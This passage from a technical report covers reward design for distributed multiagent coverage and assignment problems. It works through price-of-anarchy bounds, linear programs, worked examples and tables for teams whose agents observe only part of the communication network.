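where f(0), w(0) and f(n + 1) count as 0. The guarantee is 1/μ. This μ is a ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare and differs from the μ of the smoothness inequality. If λ_s and μ_s are the parameters of generalized smoothness, then μ = (1 + μ_s)/λ_s and λ = 1/λ_s. Solving the dual thus amounts to finding the best generalized smoothness proof. Chandan and colleagues show that in these games this proof gives the exact price of anarchy, and so the same number holds for coarse correlated equilibria.

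Many of the constraints are redundant. The only ones needed are for triples in which at least one of the three numbers is 0 or all three add up to n. This leaves 2n² + 1 constraints, or 201 for ten agents.

To find the best rule, the designer treats f(1), …, f(n) as unknowns too. The product of λ and f would make the program nonlinear, but multiplying a reward rule by a positive constant does not affect the equilibria, so the designer can absorb λ into f. The result is a linear program with n + 1 unknowns, and solving it gives the best reward rule and its guarantee. Paccagnan and colleagues note that giving different agents different rules would not improve the guarantee. With partial observation, the count of users differs from agent to agent. Singh and Brown's *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) handles this for any network by using a separate triple for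 each class of agents.

### Two agents in a covering problem

With two agents the program is small enough to solve by hand. In a covering problem w(1) = w(2) = 1, and there are nine triples:

| (a, x, b) | Users at equilibrium | Users at the optimum | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 ≤ f(1) |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 1/2 ≤ f(1) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | f(1) ≤ μ |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2f(2) ≤ μ |
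| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 ≤ μ |
| (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 ≤ μ |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 − f(2) ≤ μ |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 + f(2) ≤ μ |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 + f(1) − f(2) ≤ μ |

The first row requires f(1) to be at least 1, and a larger value would only tighten other constraints, so f(1) = 1. The last row then becomes 2 − f(2) ≤ μ. Adding it to 1 + f(2) ≤ μ gives 3 ≤ 2μ, so μ ≥ 3/2. With f(2) = 1/2 and μ = 3/2, these two constraints hold with equality and all the others also hold. The best rule therefore gives each of two users a reward of half the resource's worth, and its guarantee is 2/3. Marginal contribution has f(2) = 0, so the last row requires μ ≥ 2 and the guarantee is 1/2.

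In the covering game with resources A and B, rewarding duplication ends the bad equilibrium by drawing the idle agent 2 onto A. This move does not itself raise welfare, but it lowers agent 1's reward on A to 1/2. Agent 1 can still get 1 on B, so it moves there, and both resources are covered.

In this game any positive f(2) would be enough, but in other games an f(2) that is too small can allow a poor equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 can cover area P alone, or area Q plus a private area. Agent 2 can cover Q alone, or P plus a different private area. P and Q are worth 1 each, and the private areas are worth 1 − f(2) each. If agent 1 covers P and agent 2 covers Q, each receives a reward of 1. An agent that switched would receive f(2) from the shared area and 1 − f(2) from its private one, also 1 in total, so neither gains by switching. Welfare is 2, but it would be 4 − 2f(2) if both switched. The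 ratio is 1/(2 − f(2)), which is only 0.526 for f(2) = 0.1.

Too large a reward for sharing an area makes agents crowd together. Let agent 1 have only A, worth 1, and let agent 2 choose between A and a private area worth f(2). Agent 2 receives f(2) either way, so it may stay on A, which makes welfare 1 instead of 1 + f(2). When f(2) = 1/2, the worst ratio is 2/3 in both kinds of game.

### Larger teams

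For two agents the best rule happens to be equal share. With three they differ. For any number of agents n, and any rule with f(1) = 1 that never pays more when a resource has more users, the guarantee in covering problems is 1/(1 + χ), where χ is the largest of the numbers

j · f(j) − f(j + 1) for j = 1, …, n − 1, and (n − 1) · f(n).

With three agents, equal share has χ = 2/3 and a guarantee of 3/5. The best rule pays 1, 3/7 and 2/7, which makes all the numbers equal to 4/7, and its guarantee is 7/11. The formula gives these values for larger teams:

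| Number of agents | Marginal contribution | Equal share | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.636 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.632 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.632 |

Gairing found the best rule in 2009, before the linear programs existed. With no limit on the number of agents, the rule is given by f(1) = 1 and f(j + 1) = j · f(j) − 1/(e − 1). Every difference j · f(j) − f(j + 1) then equals 1/(e − 1), about 0.582, so the guarantee is 1/(1 + 1/(e − 1)) = 1 − 1/e. Unlike equal share's guarantee, this one barely falls as the team grows beyond three or four agents.

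The best reward rule depends on how many agents can use the same resource at once, which a designer may not know. Paccagnan and Marden's *The Risks and Rewards of Conditioning Noncooperative Designs to Additional Information* compares a safe rule, designed for the highest number possible, with riskier rules designed for fewer users. Suppose up to ten agents might share a resource. The safe rule guarantees 0.632 whatever the true number is. By the paper's formulas, a rule designed for two users guarantees 0.667 if no resource has more than two, but only 0.590 if three or more can share one, even with the best rewards for the larger groups. Designing for three when the true number is three raises the guarantee by just 0.004 over the safe rule's. In both cases the potential loss is larger than the potential gain, so the safe rule seems the sensible default.

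### Other welfare functions

In many problems a second user adds less than the first but still adds something. For a welfare function w that never falls and has diminishing returns, the curvature

c = 1 − (w(n) − w(n − 1))/w(1)

measures how far the contribution of the last user falls short of that of the first. It is 0 if every user adds the same amount and 1 in covering problems, where the last user adds nothing. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable Mechanisms for Computing Near-Optimal Utility Functions*, prove that the best achievable price of anarchy over all such functions with curvature at most c is 1 − c/e. They also give an explicit recipe for turning any of these functions into a reward rule that meets the guarantee, so a designer does not have to solve a new program for each function.

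In target assignment with n vehicles that each succeed with probability p, the curvature is 1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1). Ten vehicles with a success probability of 0.1 have a curvature of 0.613 and a guarantee of about 0.775. If the success probability is 0.8, the curvature is almost 1 and the guarantee is close to 0.632. The linear program for that specific welfare function gives a guarantee of 0.688. The curvature formula gives a lower guarantee because it must hold for every welfare function with the same curvature.

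The values 1 − 1/e and 1 − c/e are also the best that fast centralized algorithms can guarantee for the corresponding problem classes, unless P = NP. Distributing the decisions therefore does not weaken the worst-case guarantee, provided the agents reach an equilibrium. With full observation, a pure equilibrium always exists, and agents that take turns playing best responses reach one after finitely many moves. This can take very long in some games, but Paccagnan and colleagues identify common structures in which it is fast, such as games where each agent picks a fixed number of resources from a list. Coarse correlated equilibria have the same guarantee and are easier to compute.

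When users instead reinforce each other, so that each adds more than the one before, equal share is optimal. Its guarantee is n/w(n), which can be very low. For example, suppose ten agents with w(j) = j² can each use a private resource or a common one, all with value 1. If all use their private resources, each earns f(1), and an agent that moved alone to the common resource would also earn f(1). No agent gains by moving alone, so they may stay at a welfare of 10, although they could reach 100 by all using the common resource. This is true for every f, so no reward rule of this form can have a guarantee above 1/10.

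### How typical games compare with the bounds

The reward rule with the best worst-case performance may not perform best in ordinary games. Paccagnan and colleagues tested this on 100,000 random target-assignment games, each with ten vehicles, eleven targets and a success probability of 0.8. Each vehicle could choose between two randomly drawn targets. The games were small enough to find the worst equilibrium and the optimum by exhaustive search.

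| Reward rule | Guarantee | Lowest ratio found |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal share | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Best rule | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The reward rules ranked in the same order in the simulations as they did by guarantee. For any ratio up to 0.95, fewer games were at or below that ratio under the best rule than under the others. The random games were far from the worst case, partly because every option was a single target.

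In a second test, 100 wireless stations each stored up to five of 1,000 data items to serve as many requests as possible. Gairing's rule beat equal share on average and in the worst runs. Paccagnan and colleagues report convergence times for one setting, where best responses settled within 11 rounds in all 100,000 instances. These agents computed exact best responses, so the results do not show how trained policies would do with the same rewards.

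### The cost of improving the worst equilibrium

Rewarding agents for duplicating each other's choices removes bad equilibria, but it can also stop the optimum from being an equilibrium. Suppose again that agent 1 can choose only A, worth 1, and that agent 2 can choose A or a private area, now worth 0.49. With f(2) = 1/2, agent 2 gets 0.5 for choosing A, so it strictly prefers A. The only equilibrium then has welfare 1, about 0.67 of the optimal 1.49.

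*Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) studies this effect with the price of stability, which is the welfare of the best equilibrium divided by W*, again at its lowest over all games. It considers covering problems in which each agent picks one resource, and rules under which an agent's reward never rises as its resource gets more crowded. The price of stability is then the smallest value of 1/(1 + (j − 1) · f(j)) over all possible numbers of users j. The formula reflects a larger version of the example, in which j − 1 agents each leave a private area worth slightly less than f(j) to move to A. Marginal contribution has f(j) = 0 for every j above 1, so its price of stability is 1, and no other rule achieves this. The value is 1 because an optimal joint action is always an equilibrium under marginal contribution, as no agent can raise the welfare by moving alone.

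Ramaswamy and colleagues then derive the highest price of stability that is compatible with a given price of anarchy. When any number of agents can share a resource, their formula gives:

| Guarantee for the worst equilibrium | Highest possible guarantee for the best equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.846 |
| 0.60 | 0.750 |
| 0.63 | 0.677 |
| 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 | 0.632 |

The last small improvements to the guarantee for the worst equilibrium lower the guarantee for the best equilibrium the most. A rule that gives each user a third of the resource's value when two users share it, and nothing when three or more do, guarantees 0.6 for the worst equilibrium and 0.75 for the best. Gairing's rule raises the worst-equilibrium guarantee by about 0.03 but lowers the best-equilibrium guarantee by about 0.12.

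How the agents learn determines whether the guarantee for the best or the worst equilibrium matters more. Some learning algorithms provably lead agents to the best equilibrium, and with such an algorithm marginal contribution is the better reward rule. If the designer does not know which equilibrium the agents will reach, only the guarantee for the worst one applies.

Agents with more information can avoid the trade-off. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent compare the most valuable uncovered resource it could take itself with the most valuable one the team could reach through a chain of moves. In such a chain, the agent takes a teammate's resource, that teammate takes another's, and so on. If the chain reaches a more valuable resource, the agent's reward follows Gairing's rule. Otherwise, its reward is its marginal contribution. In the bad equilibrium of the covering game, agent 2 has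 no uncovered resource it can take, but it could join agent 1 on A and free agent 1 to take B. Agent 2's reward therefore follows Gairing's rule, so it joins agent 1 and starts the move to the optimum. With this switching rule, the worst equilibrium has a guarantee of 1 − 1/e in large teams, and the best equilibrium is always optimal. However, each agent needs information about resources it cannot use itself, including some that are several teammates away in the chain.

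## What is proved when agents observe only part of the network

The 1 − 1/e guarantee for covering problems requires rewards that count every user of a resource. If a vehicle's reward counts only the teammates whose messages arrive, an area already covered by a teammate whose messages do not arrive can look as valuable as an uncovered one. The guarantee then depends on the information network, and the location of missing links can matter more than their number. In the results below, each agent's reward excludes the agents it does not observe.

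### Agents that choose in turn

*Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information* (Gharesifard and Smith, 2017) studies agents that choose once, in a fixed order. Each agent picks the action that adds the most welfare, given the earlier choices it observes. Welfare has diminishing returns, and adding an action never lowers it.

If no agent observes any other, each agent i takes the action a_i that is worth most on its own. The team's welfare is at least W(a_i) for every agent i, and W(a_i) is at least W(o_i), the value of agent i's action in the team optimum, taken alone. With diminishing returns, the n values W(o_i) add up to at least the optimal welfare W*, so the largest is at least W*/n, and the team's welfare is therefore at least W*/n. If every agent observes all its predecessors, the guarantee rises from 1/n to 1/2.

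These results are also about equilibria. Information flows only from earlier to later agents, so the network has no loops. Agent 1 observes nobody, so once it has made its best choice, it has no reason to change. The same is then true of agent 2, and so on down the order. Under marginal contribution, the pure equilibria of such a network are exactly the possible outcomes of greedy choice. The guarantee is 1/2, the same as when every agent observes every other, so not observing later agents doesn't lower the worst-case guarantee.

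Most networks lie between these extremes. A clique is a group in which every pair has a link in at least one direction. If the largest clique has ω agents, Gharesifard and Smith prove that n agents achieve at least 1/(n − ω + 2) of the optimal value, or 1/5 for eight agents with a largest clique of five. Removing one link from a complete ordering lowers this bound from 1/2 to 1/3, because the agent that drops out of the clique might contribute more than all the others together.

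*The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Grimsman, Ali and colleagues, 2018) derives tighter bounds from groups of agents with no links between them. The independence number α is the size of the largest such group. Suppose each member of that group can choose either a shared area or its own private area, and every area is worth 1. No member observes another, so all of them may choose the shared area, and welfare is then 1 when it could have been α. The guarantee therefore cannot exceed 1/α.

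The lower bound uses α*, a fractional version of α. It is the largest total weight the agents can have if each weight is at least 0 and the weights in each clique add up to at most 1. In a ring of five agents, each linked to its two neighbours, a set of agents with no links among them can have at most two members, so α = 2. But every agent can have a weight of 1/2, so α* = 2.5. The guarantee for greedy choice lies between 1/(1 + α*) and 1/α*, which in this ring is between 0.29 and 0.40.

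A small covering example in the same paper has four agents, five targets and an optimal welfare of 9. Greedy agents that observe all earlier choices reach 8. If agent 2 cannot observe agent 1 and agent 4 cannot observe agent 3, the agents in each pair choose the same target and welfare falls to 6.

If the number of links is limited, a designer should divide the agents into equal groups, with full information about earlier choices inside each group and none between groups. Twelve agents in three groups of four need 18 of the 66 possible links, and the bounds place their guarantee between 1/4 and 1/3.

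The structure of the network also seems to matter in ordinary problems. Gharesifard and Smith simulated 50 agents on 100 random networks, with each agent placing one of three random discs on a square. The area covered had a rank correlation of 0.92 with an upper bound that depends only on the network.

### Valid utility games with missing links

A designer may want rewards other than marginal contribution, and two agents may observe each other. Grimsman, Brown and Marden (2022), in *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints*, therefore consider all valid utility games.

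When links are missing, the condition that the rewards sum to at most the welfare can fail. With full observation, all rewards are computed from the same joint action, so their sum cannot exceed its welfare. If two agents observe different teammates, their rewards are computed from different subsets of the actions, and each reward can be as large as the whole welfare.

The guarantee depends on the number of information groups. Two agents belong to the same information group if their rewards take exactly the same agents into account, themselves included. Within one group the rewards still sum to at most W(a). With τ groups they sum to at most τ · W(a), and the usual smoothness argument gives

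W* ≤ W(a) + τ · W(a), so W(a) ≥ W*/(1 + τ).

With full observation there is one group, and the guarantee is the usual 1/2. With four agents, removing three of the twelve links can lower it to 1/5. If agent 2 no longer observes agent 1, agent 1 no longer observes agent 3, and agent 3 no longer observes agent 4, then every agent observes a different set and τ = 4. For n agents, removing n − 1 well-chosen links is enough to lower the guarantee to 1/(n + 1). An attacker who can jam only a few links could therefore greatly weaken the guarantee.

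The games that reach this low value have rather artificial rewards. One agent earns a high reward for a nearly worthless action, but only when it observes one particular combination of choices. Grimsman and colleagues exclude such cases by also requiring consistency, which means that the reward for an action may not rise when the agent observes more teammates. Marginal contribution meets this condition. For consistent rewards, the guarantee is at least 1/(1 + α*), where α* is now computed from mutual links only. In the four-agent network, the mutual links form the chain 1–4–2–3, which has α* = 2, so the guarantee is at least 1/3 instead of 1/5.

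This bound ignores one-way links, so it can be far too low. A complete ordering has no mutual links, so the bound is only 1/(n + 1), but marginal contribution rewards guarantee 1/2 there by the greedy choice argument.

### Blind and isolated agents

Suppose that k of the n agents are compromised, in the sense that they observe nobody. Some may be blind and others isolated, and the remaining agents observe everyone except the isolated ones. In their 2020 paper, Grimsman and colleagues prove that valid utility games then have a price of anarchy of

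max(1/(2 + k), 1/n).

The value 1/n takes over only when at most one agent is uncompromised.

The proof is the smoothness argument with one extra term. The conditions for valid rewards leave only one possible reward for an agent that observes nobody, namely W(a_i), the value of its action taken alone. Let a be an equilibrium, o an optimum and K the set of compromised agents. Adding the optimal actions to the equilibrium one at a time gives

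W* ≤ W(a) + Σ_{i not in K} U_i(o_i, a_{-i}) + Σ_{i in K} W(o_i).

Diminishing returns justify both sums. A normal agent's optimal action adds no more to the full joint action than to the part the agent observes, and a compromised agent's optimal action adds no more than its value alone. At an equilibrium no agent prefers its optimal action, so

W* ≤ W(a) + Σ_{i not in K} U_i(a) + Σ_{i in K} W(a_i).

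The normal agents all take the same actions into account, so their rewards sum to at most W(a). Each compromised agent's reward is also at most W(a), but the k compromised agents' rewards can sum to as much as k · W(a), because several of them may each collect the full value of the same resource. The resulting bound is W* ≤ (2 + k) · W(a).

A game with equal-share rewards shows that the bound cannot be improved for large teams. All n agents can use a central resource worth 1. Each blind agent also has a private resource worth slightly less than 1, and each normal agent has one worth slightly less than 1/n. Every agent prefers the central resource, so they all choose it and welfare is 1. If one normal agent stayed and the others moved to their private resources, welfare would approach 2 + k as the team grows.

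Whether the compromised agents are blind or isolated makes no difference in this theorem, but it does matter under marginal contribution. Suppose the covering game with resources A and B also has a third agent and a resource C, and each resource is worth 1. Agent 1 again picks A or B, agent 2 picks A or stays idle, and agent 3 picks A or C. If agent 3 is isolated and has chosen A, agent 1 does not observe this and may also stay on A, which leaves agent 2 idle. Welfare is then 1, while the optimum is 3. If agent 3 is only blind, agent 1 observes it on A and moves to B, which raises welfare to 2.

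Grimsman and colleagues prove that marginal contribution guarantees 1/(1 + k) as soon as at least one of the k compromised agents is blind. Let B be the welfare that the blind agents provide at the equilibrium, and let G be what the normal agents add to it. The optimum is then at most the sum of these parts:

- B + 2G for the blind agents' current actions together with the normal agents' optimal ones, because the normal agents play a valid utility game on top of what the blind agents cover.
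- B for the optimal action of one blind agent.
- W(a) for the optimal action of each of the other k − 1 compromised agents.

The total is 2(B + G) + (k − 1) · W(a). Since B + G is at most W(a), this is at most (1 + k) · W(a). If all the compromised agents are isolated, the guarantee under marginal contribution stays at max(1/(2 + k), 1/n).

A five-agent example in the paper has less extreme values. Agents 1 to 5 can each choose a private area, worth 1, 3, 2, 4 and 6 respectively, or a shared area worth 5. Each agent's reward is its marginal contribution. In the optimum, worth 20, agent 1 takes the shared area and the others take their private ones.

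| Agents 3, 4 and 5 | Agents on the shared area at the worst equilibrium | Welfare | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Blind | 3 and 4 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Isolated | 2, 3 and 4 | 12 | 0.60 |

With full observation, agent 4 may occupy the shared area, because that area is worth 5 and its private area is worth 4. The others then stay away. If agents 3, 4 and 5 are blind, agent 3 also goes to the shared area, because it does not observe agent 4 there. Agent 5 stays on its private area, which is worth more. If the three are isolated, the shared area also looks free to agents 1 and 2, and in the worst case agent 2 takes it. The guarantees for these three cases are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/5, so this game is far from the worst case they allow.

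No such guarantee is possible if an agent is disabled and contributes nothing, since it may have been the only one able to reach anything of value. However, Seaton and Brown show that the guarantee with k compromised agents improves if one considers only stable equilibria (*All Stable Equilibria Have Improved Performance Guarantees in Submodular Maximization*).

### A linear program for any network

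The bounds above hold for broad classes of rewards but are often not tight. For resource-allocation games, Singh and Brown give a linear program that computes the exact pure price of anarchy for any network, welfare function and set of reward rules. It generalizes the linear program for full observation.

Two agents belong to the same class if they observe the same agents and the same agents observe them, counting each agent as observing itself. Suppose five agents all observe one another, except that agent 4 does not observe agent 5. Agents 1, 2 and 3 then form one class, and agents 4 and 5 each form a class of their own. The designer can give each class j its own reward rule f_j.

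The program counts each resource's users as before, but separately for each class: a_j members use it only at the equilibrium, x_j in both joint actions and b_j only at the optimum. Call the full list of these numbers an arrangement t, and define three totals:

- A is the number of all users at the equilibrium, the sum of a_j + x_j over all classes.
- B is the number of all users at the optimum, the sum of b_j + x_j over all classes.
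- A_j is the number of equilibrium users that class j observes.

With θ(t) for the total value of the resources with arrangement t, the worst game solves this program:

- maximize Σ θ(t) · w(B),
- subject to Σ θ(t) · [a_j · f_j(A_j) − b_j · f_j(A_j + 1)] ≥ 0 for every class j,
- and Σ θ(t) · w(A) = 1, with every θ(t) ≥ 0.

The price of anarchy is 1 divided by the maximum. The difference between A and A_j accounts for missing links, because welfare depends on all users, but the rewards of class j depend only on the users it observes. Each class also has its own equilibrium condition, since one class's losses from switching cannot offset another's gains. As with full observation, Singh and Brown show that the solution is exact by building a game in which all members of a class are in the same position.

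The dual program minimizes μ, with one multiplier λ_j ≥ 0 per class and one constraint per arrangement:

w(B) + Σ_j λ_j · [a_j · f_j(A_j) − b_j · f_j(A_j + 1)] ≤ μ · w(A).

The guarantee is 1/μ. Many of the theorems below come from picking out the few constraints that determine μ.

### One missing link in a covering problem

For two agents with full observation, the best rule in covering problems guarantees 2/3. Now let agent 1 be blind, while agent 2 still observes it. Two constraints are enough to find the new limit. Consider a resource that nobody uses at the equilibrium and only agent 1 uses at the optimum. Its constraint is

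1 ≤ λ_1 · f_1(1).

Next, consider a resource that both agents use at the equilibrium and only agent 2 uses at the optimum. Agent 1 observes only itself there, so the constraint is

1 + λ_1 · f_1(1) ≤ μ.

Together the constraints give μ ≥ 2, so no reward rule can guarantee more than 1/2. With full observation, the second constraint had f(2) in place of f_1(1), and the designer could set f(2) to 1/2. A blind agent's reward always counts one user, so f(2) never applies. The designer therefore cannot lower the agent's reward for duplicated work without also lowering its reward for useful work.

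In a simple two-agent game, resources A and C are each worth 1. Agent 2 can use only A, while agent 1 can use either. If agent 1 cannot observe agent 2, it earns the same reward on A and C under any reward rule, so it may stay on A. Welfare is then 1, whereas it would be 2 if agent 1 used C.

This game also limits the guarantee for larger teams. In any network with a missing link, two unconnected agents can take these two roles while all the others have only worthless options. Singh and Brown conclude that in covering problems, a single missing link caps the guarantee at 1/2 for every reward rule and team size, compared with about 0.63 for large teams with full observation.

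With two agents, the program gives exactly 1/2, which matches the cap, for any f(2) between 0 and 1 in agent 2's rule. Equal share and marginal contribution are therefore equally good. The guarantee is still 1/2 if agent 2 is also blind.

### Which further gaps matter

Many more links can be missing without any further loss. Singh and Brown prove that marginal contribution attains 1/2 in covering problems whenever at least one agent in each pair observes the other. Under marginal contribution, an agent earns a resource's full value if it observes no other user there, and nothing otherwise. Two users of the same resource can't both earn its value, because at least one observes the other. The rewards therefore sum to at most the welfare. An agent that could take an uncovered resource would earn its full value by doing so. The smoothness argument for full observation therefore still applies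 and gives 1/2.

A team of 15 agents can therefore lose up to 105 of its 210 one-way links and keep a guarantee of at least 1/2, provided that no pair loses both of its links. An engineer with limited bandwidth should give every pair one working link before giving any pair a second.

The count extends to networks where some agents are not linked. If the largest group of agents with no links between them has α members, up to α users of a resource may each earn its full value. The rewards then sum to at most α · W(a), and the guarantee is at least 1/(1 + α). This also explains the difference between blind and isolated agents. If at least one of k compromised agents is blind, the largest such group consists of the k compromised agents, so α is k. If all k are isolated, one normal agent can join the group, so α is k + 1.

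For covering problems with n agents, k of them compromised, Singh and Brown show that no reward rule can guarantee a price of anarchy above max(1/(1 + k), 1/n). The marginal contribution rule reaches this limit if at least one of the compromised agents is blind, so no rule has a better guarantee in that case. In a large team, the best guarantee is about 0.63 with no compromised agents, 0.5 with one blind agent, 0.33 with two and 0.17 with five.

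For a team with one blind, one isolated and two normal agents, the theorem gives 1/3. The paper's introduction states 1/2, but a small game rules that out. Suppose the blind agent, the isolated agent and one normal agent all choose an area worth 1. The normal agent has no other option, but the blind and isolated agents each also have a private area worth 1. No agent gains by moving, and welfare is 1 out of a possible 3.

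If all the compromised agents are isolated, marginal contribution is no longer the best choice. The normal agents observe one another fully, so the designer can give them Gairing's rule, which is the best rule for large teams with full observation. Each isolated agent adds 1 to μ in the network program, so k isolated agents give a guarantee of 1/(k + 1.58). With one isolated agent, this is 0.39, compared with 0.33 for marginal contribution.

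Missing observation between groups weakens the guarantee less than missing observation between individuals. Suppose there are three squads of drones, and each drone observes everyone in its own squad. Squad 2 also observes squad 1, but squad 3 neither observes the other squads nor is observed by them. Singh and Brown's bounds for such networks depend on the number of squads, not their size. In this example the upper and lower bounds coincide, so the guarantee for marginal contribution rewards is exactly 1/3, whether each squad has two drones or twenty.

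### When agents reinforce each other

By contrast, suppose welfare is supermodular, meaning each additional user of a resource adds at least as much as the one before. Singh and Brown prove that the best guarantee for full observation, n/w(n) with w(1) set to 1, is then also the best for every other information network. They also prove that setting f(j) = 1 for every j attains it. Under this rule, each agent ignores all the others and picks the action whose resources have the highest total value.

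The guarantee follows from three inequalities. Write v(a_i) for the total value of the resources in agent i's action.

- W(a) ≥ Σ_i v(a_i), because j users of a resource are worth at least j times as much as one.
- Σ_i v(a_i) ≥ Σ_i v(o_i), because each agent has picked its most valuable action.
- Σ_i v(o_i) ≥ (n/w(n)) · W*, because the welfare per user is highest when all n agents use the same resource.

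The rule needs no messages, so a communication failure cannot affect it. A pure equilibrium always exists because every agent can choose without regard to the others.

However, the remaining guarantee may be very low, as in the earlier example with ten agents and w(j) = j². Observation can also help in ways that a worst-case guarantee does not measure. Suppose that each private resource in that example is worth 1.01, while the common one is still worth 1. Under the rule that ignores others, all agents take their private resources, and welfare is 10.1. Under equal share with full observation, that outcome is still an equilibrium, but so is the one where everyone uses the common resource and welfare is 100. Each agent then earns 10 and would earn only 1.01 by switching to its private resource. A designer whose learning algorithm can find the better equilibrium would lose a great deal of welfare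 by ignoring messages.

### Keeping the full-observation rule after a failure

A designer often cannot know in advance which links will fail. Singh and Brown therefore computed the guarantees when agents keep using the rule that is best for full observation. They considered 15 agents and welfare functions w(j) = j^d, where d = 0 is a covering problem and d = 1 means that every user adds the same amount. For d = 0.25 and d = 0.75, they varied the number of blind agents from 0 to 15 and compared the full-observation rule with the best rule for each network. The guarantees were close throughout. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* reports the same result for d = 0.5, with blind and with isolated agents.

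This is numerical evidence for particular cases, not a theorem. Part of the agreement is also unavoidable, because a blind agent's reward depends only on f(1), and so the choice of rule can matter less as the number of blind agents grows. If all n agents are blind, every rule has the same guarantee, w(n)/n. For 15 agents that is 0.13 at d = 0.25, 0.26 at d = 0.5 and 0.51 at d = 0.75. Losing all communication is therefore much less serious when duplicated work still has some worth.

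The full-observation rule does worst near d = 0. Marginal contribution beats it at d = 0.25 but loses to it at d = 0.75. The difference can be substantial in a pure covering problem. Suppose one blind agent and 14 normal agents all choose an area worth 1, and the normal agents use Gairing's rule, which gives each a reward of about 0.041 when 15 agents share the area. The blind agent could instead choose a private area worth 1, and each normal agent could choose one worth 0.041. Nobody gains by moving, so welfare may stay at 1. If one normal agent stayed and everyone else moved, welfare would be 1 + 1 + 13 × 0.041, or about 2.54. With one blind agent, Gairing's rule therefore guarantees at most 0.39 of the optimal welfare, while marginal contribution guarantees 0.5. For covering problems with unreliable links, marginal contribution looks like the safer choice if failures are likely to leave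 agents blind, even though its guarantee with full observation is lower.

The same computations suggest that the best achievable guarantee falls as a network loses links. For the same number of compromised agents, the guarantee was higher when those agents were blind than when they were isolated. Singh and Brown have not proved that this holds in general.

### Games without a pure equilibrium

All the results from the network program concern pure equilibria, but with some networks a game may have none. Suppose agent 1 observes agent 2, agent 2 observes agent 3, and agent 3 observes agent 1. Each can choose a shared area worth 1 or a private area worth 0.5, and rewards are marginal contributions. An agent then prefers the shared area exactly when the teammate it observes is not there. In a pure equilibrium, each agent would therefore have to choose differently from the one it observes, which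 is impossible for three agents with only two options.

At least one agent in each pair observes the other here, so the theorem for such networks guarantees at least half the optimal welfare at every pure equilibrium. But this game has no pure equilibrium, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and agents that take turns playing best responses cycle forever. Welfare in this cycle alternates between 1.5 and the optimum of 2, which keeps it above half the optimum, but the pure price of anarchy doesn't ensure this. Singh and Brown suggest studying the long-run behaviour of learning rules in such games instead.

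A game always has a pure equilibrium if the network has no loops, because the agents can choose in order. It also has one if every agent is blind, isolated or normal, because the blind and isolated agents choose first and the normal agents then play an ordinary game with full observation among themselves. Singh and Brown search for the best reward rule only in this second kind of network, because every rule there leads to games with pure equilibria.

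### The size of the program

The other limit is computational. The number of constraints in the dual program is the product of 2κ_j² + 2 over all classes, where κ_j is the number of agents in class j. For the five agents with one missing link, that is 20 × 4 × 4 = 320. If each of n agents is in a class of its own, the total is 4^n, which is about a million for ten agents and more than a billion for 15.

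Symmetry can reduce the number of constraints. Strictly speaking, blind agents belong to separate classes because they do not observe one another, but *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* shows that they can be grouped into one class in the program. With five blind and ten normal agents, this cuts the number from about 207,000 to about 10,500. A team of robots whose links depend on their positions will rarely have that much symmetry. For such a team, the bounds based on groups without links may be the only practical ones, and they must be recalculated whenever the robots' movement changes the network.

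## Learning errors and limited observation in one bound

The results on limited observation assume that every agent has found a best response, and the results on imperfect play assume that every reward counts the whole team. A trained team may violate both assumptions. The two kinds of bound are easy to combine because the proofs use the equilibrium condition only once per agent, and an error term can be added at that point. This report derives the combined bounds below from the published proofs, and they do not appear in the papers.

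### Errors in a team with compromised agents

Suppose that k agents in a valid utility game are blind or isolated, and call this set K. Let a be any joint action and o an optimal one. Agent i would gain at most e_i by switching alone to o_i, where the gain is in the reward that agent i actually receives, with unobserved teammates left out. The proof by Grimsman and colleagues contains an inequality that holds for every joint action, equilibrium or not:

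W* ≤ W(a) + Σ_{i not in K} U_i(o_i, a_{-i}) + Σ_{i in K} W(o_i).

The errors enter in the next two steps:

- For a normal agent, U_i(o_i, a_{-i}) ≤ U_i(a) + e_i, and the normal agents' rewards sum to at most W(a).
- For a compromised agent, W(o_i) ≤ W(a_i) + e_i, and W(a_i) is at most W(a).

Adding everything up gives W* ≤ (2 + k) · W(a) + Σ_i e_i, and therefore

W(a) ≥ (W* − Σ_i e_i)/(2 + k).

The same bound holds for average welfare over many rounds if e_i is agent i's average regret. If at least one compromised agent is blind and rewards are marginal contributions, the 2 + k in the bound becomes 1 + k. In the proof of that case, the normal agents' errors enter through the smaller game they play among themselves, and the compromised agents' errors enter as before.

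For ten agents and W* = 100, the bounds are:

| Compromised agents | Any valid rewards, no error | Any valid rewards, error of 2 each | Marginal contribution with a blind agent, no error | Marginal contribution with a blind agent, error of 2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

The errors total a fifth of W*, so they reduce every guarantee by a fifth of its value, however limited the observation. The two losses multiply, and an engineer can estimate them separately.

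A small covering game reaches the combined bound. Agent 1 picks A or B, agent 2 picks A or stays idle, and agent 3, which is isolated, picks A or C. A is worth 1, B 1.5 and C 1.4, and each agent's reward is its marginal contribution. Agents 1 and 3 both pick A, with errors of 0.5 and 0.4, and agent 2 stays idle because it would add nothing on A. Welfare is therefore 1. The optimum is 3.9 and the errors sum to 0.9, so the bound is (3.9 − 0.9)/3 = 1, which equals the welfare.

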